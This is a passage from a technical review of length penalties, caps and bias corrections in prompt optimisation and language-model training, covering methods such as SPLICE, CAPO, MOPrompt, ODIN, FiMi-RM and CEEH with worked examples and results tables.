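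which is zero when c = Cov(S, L)/Var(L). Covariant parsimony pressure recalculates this value in every generation, so that selection makes programs neither longer nor shorter on average. In the refund example, the score rose by 0.004 per word and had no other connection with length, so c would be 0.004.

This value of c is also the slope of a straight line fitted to scores against lengths, so it includes any tendency for longer texts to be better. If the shop's longer prompts score higher because they contain rules that customers need, covariant parsimony pressure cancels that advantage along with any bias.

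It also doesn't stop growth that comes from the edits themselves. If all eight new versions of a prompt add a 25-word rule, the penalty lowers their scores equally and the prompt grows anyway. A penalty can prevent this only if the unedited prompt stays in the comparison.

### Charges relative to a starting length

A price per word doesn't transfer well between tasks, because 100 extra words mean little in a 5,000-word prompt and a lot in a 60-word one. Some optimisers therefore measure length against a starting prompt. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, present an optimiser from Amazon Web Services that edits prompts block by block. Its length charge is

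κ(p) = max(0, L(p)/L(seed) − 1),

and its objective is F(p) − λκ(p), where F is a score between 0 and 1. A prompt twice as long as the seed has a charge of 1 and loses λ.

With λ = 0.02, growing from a 200-word seed to 500 words gives a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score by the equivalent of 3 points of accuracy. Adding the same 300 words to a 50-word seed gives a penalty of 6, which lowers the score by 12 points. The model takes just as long to read the extra words in both cases, so the fourfold difference comes only from the seed's length. A padded seed therefore reduces the penalty on later growth. The padding can also remain, because the penalty is already zero at the seed's length and cutting words doesn't lower it further.

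Zehle and colleagues use a different reference length in CAPO. Their objective is

f(p) − γ × (tokens in p / tokens in the longest starting prompt),

where f is accuracy and γ is a weight that the user fixes before the run. The token count covers worked examples as well as instructions. Since the denominator doesn't change during a run, this is a constant price per token, and unlike SPLICE's charge it continues to reward cuts below the starting length. But one unusual starting prompt can change the price. If fourteen of them have 40 tokens and the fifteenth has 400, every token costs a tenth of what it would cost without the fifteenth.

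### How much score a penalty can cost

Acharya and colleagues prove a limit on how much score their penalty can sacrifice. Let p\* be the prompt with the highest score F, and let q be the prompt with the highest penalised score. Since q does at least as well as p\* under the penalty,

F(q) − λκ(q) ≥ F(p\*) − λκ(p\*).

Rearranging, and using the fact that κ is never negative,

F(p\*) − F(q) ≤ λ(κ(p\*) − κ(q)) ≤ λκ(p\*).

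So the loss is at most λ times the length charge of the unpenalised optimum. If that optimum has 500 words and the seed has 200, a λ of 0.02 lowers the score by at most 3 points. For the shop, whose seed has 60 words, an optimum of 560 words would raise the limit to about 17 points, which is a much weaker guarantee.

The proof uses no facts about prompts or language models, and Acharya and colleagues point out that no experiment could violate the bound. But the bound applies to the score being optimised, which may differ from true quality. If a judge overrates long text, some of the lost score may not matter to customers. If the scored conversations never include a smoking battery, dropping the rule about it doesn't lower the score, and the loss in quality can exceed the bound. The bound also compares exact optima, and a real search may find neither.

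Comparing q with the seed gives a limit on length as well. The seed has no length charge, so F(q) − λκ(q) must be at least F(seed), and therefore

κ(q) ≤ (F(q) − F(seed))/λ.

If the shop's seed is 70% accurate, no prompt can improve on it by more than 30 points. At λ = 0.02, a 30-point gain offsets a length penalty of 15 (before multiplying by λ), which allows 960 words. At λ = 0.1, it offsets a penalty of 3, which allows 240 words. A developer who finds it hard to decide how much accuracy a word is worth could instead choose the longest acceptable prompt and calculate λ from that.

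SPLICE offers no evidence of how well its penalty works. The main text gives λ as 0 in every reported run, and an appendix repeats this for every benchmark result. Acharya and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that longer prompts add cost and delay, and that they expect a proposer to mostly add text, but they didn't measure that growth.

The penalty could have changed the results considerably, judging by one of their published prompts. The prompt for AIME, a mathematics competition, grew more than tenfold from a seed of about 33 words, partly because it gained five worked examples. The longer prompt scored 64.4%, about 15 points above the published baseline. At λ = 0.02, the penalty would have subtracted more than 18 points for its length. If the seed scored about as well as the baseline, it would have ranked above the longer prompt.

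### Caps and thresholds

A hard cap accepts a prompt only if

L(p) ≤ M,

where M is the maximum length. In effect, words are free up to M and no gain in accuracy can pay for one more. With a cap of 500 words, the shop could keep a 498-word prompt that contains eight useless rules and would have to reject a 510-word prompt that contains only useful ones. A program that cuts off text at the limit, instead of rejecting it, is worse still. It would delete the end of the prompt, which is often where the newest rules are.

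A cap makes sense when a prompt becomes much less practical beyond a certain length, for instance because it is too slow for live use. Once the prompt reaches the limit, the proposer has to remove something before it can add a rule. But it still has no evidence about which rules are useless, so it may remove a useful one.

A softer version starts charging shortly before the limit. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, use such a penalty, adapted from a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO, to train models that draw up floor plans. With a maximum length M and a warning zone of width W, it adds the following to the reward:

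| Length of the output | Amount added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to M − W | 0 |
| Between M − W and M | (M − W − L)/W |
| Above M | −1 |

With M = 600 words and W = 100, a text of up to 500 words loses nothing, a 560-word text loses 0.6, and a text over 600 words loses 1. Unlike a cap, the ramp lets a text exceed the threshold if it is good enough.

As Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues note, this penalty gives no incentive to write less than the threshold, so a text can fill all 500 unpenalised words with padding. That may not matter in their case, because their longest pre-training example had 785 tokens and the models could generate up to 2,048. A penalty near that limit would affect only output that had gone badly wrong. The penalty had the same weight as the reward for correct geometry, so exceeding the maximum could reduce a plan's score by as much as perfect geometry would raise it.

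### Breaking ties

The mildest length penalty uses length only to break ties between prompts with equal scores. Ties are common on small validation sets, so this can remove a lot of text. On 30 conversations, an optimiser that deletes the shop's slightly harmful gift-wrapping rule only when the score improves keeps the rule 59% of the time. If it also deletes the rule when scores are tied, it keeps it 23% of the time.

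By the same arithmetic, an optimiser that breaks ties by length would often delete useful rules. A rule that corrects 3% of replies and spoils 2% raises accuracy by one point, but the optimiser would delete it 59% of the time. It would almost always delete the rule about smoking batteries, because the scores with and without that rule would almost always tie.

A small penalty weight can act as a tie-break without anyone intending it. With 30 conversations, each correct reply adds 3.3 points. At λ = 0.02, lengthening the prompt from 200 to 500 words subtracts 3 points, so the penalty can't outweigh one extra correct reply. With 300 conversations, each correct reply adds a third of a point, and the same penalty outweighs eight of them. Acharya and colleagues write that λ "breaks ties toward shorter prompts", but this is true only when the penalty is smaller than the gain from one correct reply.

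### Choosing from a set of trade-offs

Choosing how heavily to penalise length is difficult before anyone knows how much accuracy the extra words will add. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) call this choice "a non-trivial task for users" in *MO-CAPO*, a successor to CAPO. Their optimiser returns a set of prompts with different balances of accuracy and cost, and the user chooses among them at the end.

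Câmara, Luz and colleagues (2025), in *MOPrompt*, do this with accuracy and prompt length. They minimise two quantities together,

(number of tokens in p, error rate of p).

One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and length and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of prompts that no other candidate dominates. In each round, MOPrompt pools the old and new prompts and sorts them into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the front of what remains, and so on. MOPrompt fills the next generation from the best layers. If a whole layer doesn't fit, it keeps the prompts that differ most from their neighbours in length and accuracy.

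In a test on 100 Portuguese film reviews, with the small model Gemma-2B and no worked examples, the front ran from a 10-token prompt with 79% accuracy to a 12-token prompt with 85%, a gain of 3 percentage points per added token. A version of EvoPrompt, which ignored length, found a 19-token prompt with 87% accuracy, a gain of about 0.3 points for each of the seven further tokens. A developer willing to give up one percentage point of accuracy for each token saved would therefore choose the 12-token prompt, while one willing to give up only a tenth of a point would choose the 19-token prompt.

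The comparison is too small to show much about real instructions. The last 2 points represent two reviews out of 100, and Câmara and colleagues appear to have used the same reviews to select the prompts and to report their accuracy. They also told the proposer to write short prompts in both methods.

A Pareto front can contain prompts that no linear penalty would select. Suppose three prompts have 100, 200 and 300 words and score 70%, 74% and 80%. All three are on the front because each longer prompt scores higher. The 200-word prompt beats the 100-word one only if λ is below 0.04 points per word, and beats the 300-word one only if λ is above 0.06. No value of λ meets both conditions, so a linear penalty never selects the 200-word prompt, even though it may be the one that a developer with a limit on delay needs.

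A front doesn't prevent bloat at its long end, because the most accurate prompt stays on it whatever its length. A user who always chooses that prompt has in effect set λ to zero. A short prompt that does well on a few examples by luck can also dominate a better, longer one and remove it from the front. Büssing and colleagues warn that prompts on the front for the development data can be dominated on test data. One of their measures therefore imitates the user's choice. They sample many possible preferences between accuracy and cost, pick the best prompt for each on the development data, and score those picks on the test data.

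The number of candidates also affects whether a Pareto front can guide the search. *MAGE* (2026) optimises three objectives, including accuracy and token count. When it proposed three prompts a round, accuracy varied too little for the front to guide the search. With five prompts a round, the front became informative.

Büssing and colleagues also replace prompt length with a cost that weights input and output tokens. A penalty on prompt length alone can penalise an addition that saves money overall. Suppose the shop adds a 12-word rule that limits replies to two sentences and shortens the average reply by 50 tokens. Zehle and colleagues quote GPT-4.1 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, the rule costs about $32 over a million calls and saves $400.

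### A minimum level of accuracy

A developer may find it easier to say how accurate a prompt must be than what a word is worth. The problem then becomes

minimise L subject to R ≥ C,

where R is accuracy and C is the lowest acceptable value. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, use this form to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. They argue that methods with a fixed penalty need extensive trial and error for each subject and model size.

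With GRPO, the training algorithm they use, a fixed weight can be misleading. GRPO takes several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. With a penalty of λ × L, the division then cancels λ, so a tiny weight favours short responses as strongly as a huge one. If some responses are wrong, the size of λ does matter.

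The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to give any shortfall in accuracy a weight μ and look for the length that minimises

L + μ(C − R).

The weight adjusts itself by the rule

μ ← μ + η(C − R),

where η sets the speed and μ can't fall below zero. While accuracy is too low, μ rises. Once accuracy exceeds the floor, μ falls. Note that μ multiplies accuracy, whereas λ multiplies length. For a given μ, minimising this expression is the same as maximising R − L/μ, so the weight on length is 1/μ. Words become cheap when accuracy is too low and expensive when there is some to spare.

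Gao and colleagues consider this continuous adjustment impractical for training language models, because it needs carefully tuned speeds and many steps. Their method, PALU, instead gives each question its own limit on response length and changes that limit based on the model's pass rate on the question in the previous round. If the pass rate was at least C, which they set at 80%, PALU lowers the limit. Otherwise it restores the maximum, which was 16,000 tokens in their main experiment.

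The size of the cut depends on the lengths of the correct responses. In the main experiment, it is the difference between the longest length and the median. If the correct responses to a question had 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and the limit was 4,000, the new limit would be 2,000. If they all had about the same length, the limit would hardly change.

PALU limits the length of responses, but a developer could apply the same principle to prompts by choosing the shortest one that meets an accuracy floor. Accuracy above the floor would then not affect the choice. With a floor of 80%, a 100-word prompt at 81% would beat a 110-word prompt at 95%. If no prompt could reach the floor, the rule would never allow any shortening.

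Noise can also let a prompt pass an accuracy floor it should fail. On 30 conversations, a prompt with a true accuracy of 75% has about a 35% chance of meeting an 80% floor, so an optimiser that tests many short prompts will probably find one that passes by luck.

### Charging for length and correcting a scorer

A length penalty can serve two separate purposes. It can account for a real disadvantage of longer text, or correct for a scorer that rates longer text too highly. The formula can be the same in both cases, but the right value of λ is different.

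Suppose a judge's score is

S = Q + βL,

where Q is quality and β is the credit it wrongly gives for each word. With a penalty, the score becomes

S − λL = Q + (β − λ)L.

The bias disappears only if λ = β. A smaller λ leaves a weaker bias towards longer text, and a larger λ lets shorter text score higher even when it is slightly worse.

In the refund example, β was 0.004, and choosing the best of eight versions added about 10 words a round. The table shows how different penalties affect that growth and how the penalised score changes when the proposer adds a 25-word passage.

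| λ per word | Change in length from selection, per round | Score for a useless passage | Score for a passage that adds 0.05 to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 words | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| 0.002 | +5 words | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.004 | 0 words | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.008 | −10 words | −0.10 | −0.05 |

At 0.008, the penalty removes the useful passage along with the useless one. At 0.004 the judge is fair but, like the shop's answer key, indifferent to useless text, so the prompt can still grow. Removing useless text takes a λ above β, and the excess should match the real cost of a word. If that cost is c, measured in units of quality, the right weight is

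λ = β + c.

A passage then survives only if it improves quality by more than it costs.

Developers can estimate β with the padding test. If a judge gives padded answers half a mark more for 114 extra words, β is about 0.004 marks per word. The estimate may not hold at every length. If the judge stops rewarding extra words beyond 300, a λ of 0.004 offsets the judge's bias up to that point, but after it the penalty deducts marks that the judge never added.

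Another reason relative penalties correct a judge's length bias poorly is that the λ they need depends on the seed's length. With SPLICE's form of the penalty, cancelling a bias of 0.004 per word requires a λ of 0.8 for a 200-word seed but 0.2 for a 50-word seed, even though the judge is the same.

For instructions, the two reasons usually concern different texts, since the judge's bias depends on the length of the replies and the cost comes from the length of the prompt. A judge that overrates long replies already encourages the optimiser to drop a rule limiting them to two sentences. A penalty on prompt length encourages it further, because dropping the rule also shortens the prompt. The shop would do better with separate terms,

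S − β × (length of the reply) − c × (length of the prompt),

so that the first subtraction corrects the judge and the second charges for the instructions.

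## Results of penalties and corrections on model responses

A developer can easily measure whether a penalty made responses shorter, but finding out whether it made them worse requires a judge, and a judge with a length bias can give a misleading answer. Suppose the shop's penalty cuts the average reply from 150 words to 75 without any loss of quality. A judge with a padding score of 0.24 that never calls a tie would prefer the old replies in 62% of pairs, and the shop would conclude that the penalty had made its replies worse.

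If a judge that favours long text prefers the short replies, they are probably better, because they won despite the bias. That result can show that a length penalty did no harm. A preference for the long replies can't show that the penalty did harm, because the judge's bias could explain it. To find out whether a penalty did harm, researchers have compared responses of equal length, asked people to judge them, used answer keys, or corrected the judge's verdicts statistically.

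Word counts also don't show how many of the words were unnecessary. Borisov and colleagues' YapBench measures this for requests that need only a short answer, such as a simple factual question or a one-line command. It counts the characters that an assistant writes beyond a minimal sufficient answer. Across 76 assistants, the median excess varied about tenfold. However, the method needs a known ideal answer, which most questions used to test length penalties don't have.

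### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a fixed baseline's, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length changes the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against its own ordinary responses by definition, but this rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

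Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts,

P(win) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d/s) + i),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term m stands for the difference in quality between the two models, and i adjusts for how hard the instruction is. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra hundred words matter more than the tenth. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

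The concise version of GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 22.9%, which is −1.21 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Controlling for length raises the win rate to 41.9%, or −0.33 in log-odds. If all the instructions were alike, the regression would have split −1.21 into −0.33 for quality and about −0.9 for length, so length would account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. The same correction reduces the detailed version's win rate from 64.3% to 51.6%.

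The remaining gap between 41.9% and 50% may mean that the concise responses left out something useful, or that the correction was too weak.

Dubois and colleagues found that the correction brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also like long responses, so the agreement doesn't prove that the corrected figures are free of length bias.

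A more serious problem for anyone testing a penalty is that φ comes from the tested model's own responses. If its shorter responses lose because they omit something, the regression attributes the loss to length and removes it. Dubois and colleagues showed this by truncating GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They now restrain φ so that the regression attributes poor results to quality first. This lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

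An excessive length penalty produces a pattern similar to that of deliberate truncation, in which the shortest responses are bad because they are too short. A length-controlled win rate could make this damage look smaller than it is. Reporting it alongside the raw win rate is safest, since a raw win rate that does not fall as responses get shorter needs no correction.

### A length term in direct preference optimisation

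Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. Instead, it gives each response in a preference pair an implicit reward,

r = k × log(probability now / probability before training),

so r is positive if the model has become more likely to write that response. The constant k controls how far the model can drift from its starting point, and a smaller k allows more drift. Training then adjusts the model to raise

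P = logistic(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

across all the pairs.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that direct preference optimization exaggerates small differences in length in the data. In a set of conversations with an assistant, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries, preferred ones averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. Yet the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

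To counter this, they started from an objective that subtracts λ × length from the reward, and worked out what it implies for DPO. The result is one extra term:

P = logistic(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + λ × (length of preferred − length of rejected)).

The plus sign works as a penalty because it lowers P for pairs in which people chose the shorter response, and a pair affects training most when P is low. At the start of training, both rewards are zero. With λ at 0.01, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer begins with P = 0.73, so the model learns little from it. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, P begins at 0.27, and the pair has about 2.7 times as much influence on the first update.

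Park and colleagues tested this on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4 compare 256 responses from each version with the preferred responses in the data. The length term made responses much shorter without significantly changing win rates, which rose slightly for conversations and fell slightly for summaries. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, this suggests that the shorter ones were at least about as good.

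They also compared models whose responses had the same average length, which largely avoids the judge's bias. Some of these models wrote short responses because a large k had kept them close to the starting model. Others had a small k and a length penalty. The penalised models had higher win rates, by close to 20% for conversations and 15% for summaries. Restricting all change is thus a poor way to restrict length, because it also blocks improvements unrelated to length. The models are small and old, but this reasoning doesn't depend on their size.

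### Taking length out of the reward

A length penalty reduces the score a biased scorer gives, but doesn't change the scorer. Several groups have instead tried to train reward models whose scores don't depend on length. This requires access to the scorer's training, so it can't fix a commercial model that a developer uses as a judge.

Shen and colleagues use a product of experts, a technique that combines two models by multiplying their outputs. The main expert is a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The other has only 560 million and a higher learning rate, which tends to make a model pick up simple patterns. Random noise added to the small model's input obscures the meaning of the text but not its length. They train the two models together to predict which response people prefer. Where length alone predicts the choice, the small model can supply the prediction, so training does less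 to teach the main model the same shortcut. They then discard the small model and use the main one for reinforcement learning.

The correction reduced the growth of Alpaca's responses from 34% to 14%. Human annotators and GPT-4 both favoured these shorter responses over the longer ones from ordinary training, with win rates of 57.5% and 59.6% respectively (counting ties as half a win), though the sample of human verdicts was small. The correction was only partial, however, lowering the correlation between reward and length by about a fifth across three reward models (in one, from 0.39 to 0.30).

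Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, specify what the discarded part should learn. Their reward model has two heads, final layers that each turn the same internal representation of a response into a number. Training has three parts:

- The sum of the two numbers has to predict which response people prefer.
- A second term pushes the length head's correlation with response length towards 1 and the quality head's towards 0.
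- A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the text.

Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. Its correlation with length was −0.03, and it predicted human preferences with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

Reward scores can still depend on length when their correlation with it is near zero, because correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. The ordinary reward model was right in 86.8% of pairs when people preferred the longer response and 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one, a gap of 47.5 points. With *ODIN*'s quality head, the gap was still 37 points, although such a gap doesn't prove a bias.

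*ODIN* tested a plain length penalty, which improved the balance between GPT-4's scores and length, but two-headed models did better at the same length. Eight students compared responses from the best models of each kind at three matched lengths, between about 220 and 265 tokens, and preferred *ODIN*'s at all three. The students were told to consider brevity, but this can't have mattered much because the lengths were matched. The plain penalty had fewer runs, so its best setting may have been missed. Even with more runs, a fixed λ that cancels the bias at the start of training may be wrong by the end, because the relation between reward and length shifts as the model's responses change.

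Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to make the reward independent of length, whether or not the relationship between the two is linear. They call this causal regularisation because they want the reward to stay the same if only the length of the response changes. They can't observe this directly, since nobody has a version of each response at every length, so they sort the responses into bins by length and measure how much the distribution of scores differs between each pair of bins. They add up these differences, multiply the sum by a weight, and use the result as a penalty in training the reward model.

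If long responses in the data are better, forcing equal scores in every bin underrates them. A second version avoids this by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, so longer responses can score higher on average if people preferred more of them.

With Llama 3 8B, both versions gave higher win scores at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Wang and colleagues also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each question and found that a heavier weight moved shorter responses up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, which it is up to a point, but a heavy enough weight could create a bias towards short responses.

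The two versions can also differ unpredictably in their effect on accuracy. In a separate experiment on film reviews, Wang and colleagues used the technique to stop a model from associating mentions of music with praise. Accuracy on reviews that mentioned music was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the simple version, and 56% with the version that treats preferred and rejected responses separately.

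### Fitting the shape of the bias

A penalty of λ per word assumes that every extra word inflates the score by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, checked this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in places sloped slightly down.

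Their correction, FiMi-RM, replaces the straight line with this curve. They first train an ordinary reward model and fit the curve to its scores. Then they train the reward model further, so that it still predicts human preferences but its scores no longer correlate with the curve's predictions. Because the bias changes during this training, they alternate between updating the reward model and refitting the curve, switching every eight steps.

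Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models. They used each one to relabel 8,000 pairs of responses, then trained a language model on those pairs with DPO. The table gives the trained model's average response length in tokens, its length-controlled win rate against the starting model with GPT-4 as the judge, and its accuracy on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions.

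| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: length | Win rate | IFEval | Gemma2-9B: length | Win rate | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6% | 17.4% | 267 | 57.4% | 18.0% |
| Plain length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 16.6% | 250 | 57.8% | 18.2% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 18.6% | 214 | 58.0% | 17.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 174 | 62.2% | 19.0% | 189 | 59.5% | 19.6% |

The plain penalty shortened responses by 11% on Qwen and 6% on Gemma, with no clear effect on quality. A win rate over 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the differences between the first three rows are too small to be meaningful. FiMi-RM shortened responses by about 30%, and its lead in win rate on Qwen is probably real. Its raw win rate on Qwen was also the highest, at 67.3% against 61.7% for the ordinary reward model, even though GPT-4's bias should have put its shorter responses at a disadvantage. The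 top methods rank in the same order on IFEval, which needs no judge, but the margins are small.

The table includes only one weight, λ, for the plain penalty, and a heavier one might have shortened responses more. It shows that a fitted correction can greatly shorten responses without loss, but a well-chosen λ might do the same.

FiMi-RM also came closest to being equally accurate whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. On Gemma, the ordinary reward model was right 80.9% of the time when people preferred the longer response and 47.6% when they preferred the shorter one. FiMi-RM scored 69.1% and 66.4%. Zhao and colleagues concede that equal accuracy may not be the right goal, because people often have good reasons to prefer a more detailed answer, and some requests explicitly ask for one.

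### A dose-response curve from clinical reasoning

Most of these experiments report one or two penalty strengths. In *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026) tried three, as well as no penalty, on Qwen3-1.7B, which they used to answer medical questions. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, but its explanations were too long to be useful at the bedside.

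Abbas and colleagues apply the penalty while the model learns from worked medical examples, without a reward model or preference data. The usual training method adjusts a model's weights in the direction that lowers its error, but a token count provides no such direction because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same. The penalty therefore raises the probability of the token that ends a response once the text has passed a set budget, and λ controls the strength of this effect.

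| λ | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Word overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256.0 | 40.8% | 0.162 |
| 0.25 | 69.7 | 44.0% | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 66.2 | 31.9% | 0.154 |
| 1.0 | 65.2 | 4.6% | 0.152 |

The lightest penalty removed almost three-quarters of the length without reducing accuracy. Doubling λ removed another 3.5 tokens but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Doubling it again removed one more token, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A developer who tracked only average length and overlap with reference answers would have seen no sign of this drop in accuracy between λ = 0.25 and λ = 1.0.

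The one-token difference in length probably didn't cause the difference in accuracy. Abbas and colleagues measured length and overlap on 1,000 open-ended questions but accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice ones. They report that at λ = 1.0 most responses were one or two tokens long. That can't be true of a set that averages 65 tokens unless a few responses are extremely long, so it presumably describes the multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so at 4.6% the model was mostly failing to give a valid answer. The penalty had trained the model to stop before answering, but this hardly showed on the open-ended questions, which the length column covers.

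The improvement at λ = 0.25 is less certain than the collapse. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 3.2 points is about one and a half standard errors. A token limit may also have put the unpenalised model at a disadvantage. Its responses averaged 256.0 tokens, which matches the limit in one published example. There, the model discusses a pregnant woman's bleeding and reaches 256 tokens without naming a diagnosis. (The set-up description gives the limit as 128, which can't be right for these responses.) If most of the unpenalised responses stopped at the limit, some errors were unfinished answers, and a higher limit might have removed the penalty's advantage. The true reduction in length would also be greater than 73%.

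The curve is good evidence that increasing a penalty fourfold or less can turn it from harmless to disastrous, but weak evidence that brevity improves medical reasoning.

### Penalties on reasoning

Reasoning models often write several thousand tokens of working before they answer. Mathematics problems are a good test of whether all of this working is necessary, because they have answer keys.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that length penalties fail on hard problems because they make a model too predictable. During reinforcement learning, the model finds solutions by trying different approaches. A penalty rewards whichever short approach works first, and the model soon stops trying others. This does little harm on easy problems, where a short approach usually exists, but on hard ones the model may never find the longer approach it needs.

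Their method, CEEH, treats problems differently according to how often the model solves them. If its record on a problem is worse than its average over all problems, training gives extra encouragement to varied responses. The length penalty also depends on the problem. For a correct response of length L, it is

(L − L_min)/L_min,

where L_min is the length of the shortest correct response to that problem so far. If the shortest correct solution has 1,000 tokens, a correct one with 1,500 has a penalty of 0.5. Wrong responses have no length penalty. The penalty also applies only while the model is solving the problem more often than it has in the past, so it switches off when shorter reasoning starts to cost accuracy.

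The table compares CEEH with a plain length penalty and with LC-R1, an earlier method for compressing reasoning. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each cell gives average length in tokens and accuracy. The school problems are from GSM8K, and the other rows are competition problems from AMC, OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME.

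| Problems | No penalty | Plain penalty | LC-R1 | CEEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1,479, 91.2% | 931, 91.6% | 450, 88.1% | 646, 91.3% |
| AMC | 5,646, 86.9% | 4,937, 85.0% | 3,453, 79.1% | 3,474, 87.3% |
| Olympiad | 7,413, 65.5% | 6,411, 64.8% | 4,041, 58.7% | 4,383, 66.9% |
| AIME | 10,958, 36.7% | 10,173, 35.6% | 7,150, 36.2% | 7,311, 36.3% |

On school problems, the plain penalty removed 37% of the reasoning without lowering accuracy, so at least that much was unnecessary. LC-R1 removed 70% and lost three points. On competition problems, the plain penalty removed only 7% to 14% and lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points, a drop that could be noise.

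The AMC row is the most informative because LC-R1 and CEEH produced reasoning of almost the same length, but LC-R1 lost about 8 points of accuracy and CEEH lost none. Whether accuracy falls must therefore depend on more than the length of the reasoning, including which problems get shorter reasoning and what the model keeps. Luo and colleagues didn't rerun LC-R1, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap. CEEH differs from the other methods in its penalty and in its encouragement of varied responses, and these results can't separate the effects of the two.

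A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same contrast on AMC. LC-R1 cut its reasoning from about 8,100 tokens to about 3,600, and its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 59.0%. A variant of CEEH cut the reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and raised accuracy to 72.3%. A penalty that is safe for one model can reduce another's accuracy, even on the same problems. On the Olympiad problems, LC-R1 shortened the small model's reasoning by 58% and its accuracy rose slightly, from 41.5% to 42.7%, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost almost 7 points.

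## Results of penalties and caps on instructions

The most direct test of limiting an optimised prompt's length is a capped version of GEPA in *ESPO*. It adds to ordinary GEPA an instruction for the proposer to write compact prompts and a limit that is supposed to keep every prompt within 1.2 times the seed's length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the proposer and the model doing the tasks, and each benchmark had 70 training, 30 validation and 500 test examples.

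With both changes, the average prompt length fell from 1,878 characters to 1,171, while average accuracy hardly changed, from 70.91% to 71.00%. The table gives length in characters and accuracy for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Seed length | GEPA | Capped GEPA | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 609 | 1,279, 68.6% | 740, 71.0% | 774, 74.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57 | 1,163, 89.6% | 663, 89.4% | 766, 94.5% |
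| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 660, 96.8% | 660, 96.6% | 660, 96.8% |
| HotpotQA | 89 | 2,845, 44.0% | 751, 39.8% | 1,008, 44.8% |
| Inference (ScoNe) | 381 | 1,948, 85.0% | 1,171, 86.8% | 1,124, 89.4% |
| Fact checking (HoVer) | 187 | 2,736, 53.6% | 2,311, 54.2% | 1,934, 62.4% |
| Privacy (PUPA) | 67 | 2,518, 58.8% | 1,904, 59.2% | 765, 60.0% |

*ESPO* treats this as a failure of length control because accuracy didn't improve. But a developer who wants a shorter prompt would be pleased to remove 700 characters with no average loss of accuracy, and most of that text was bloat by the earlier definition.

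The exception is HotpotQA, where the cap shortened the prompt by 74%, the largest cut, and accuracy fell by 4.2 points. *ESPO* suggests that the cap made GEPA discard rules indiscriminately. This is plausible, but nobody compared the rules it kept with those it discarded. ESPO's own HotpotQA prompt was about a third as long as GEPA's and at least as accurate, so a short prompt can do well on this benchmark if it keeps the right rules.

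Even the HotpotQA drop could be luck, because the capped version ran only once per benchmark. Repeated runs of ordinary GEPA on HotpotQA had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so two single runs would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance. If the capped version varies as much as the ordinary one, the average over all seven benchmarks would typically differ by about 1 point by chance. The cap's true effect on average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 2-point gain.

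### A cap that didn't hold

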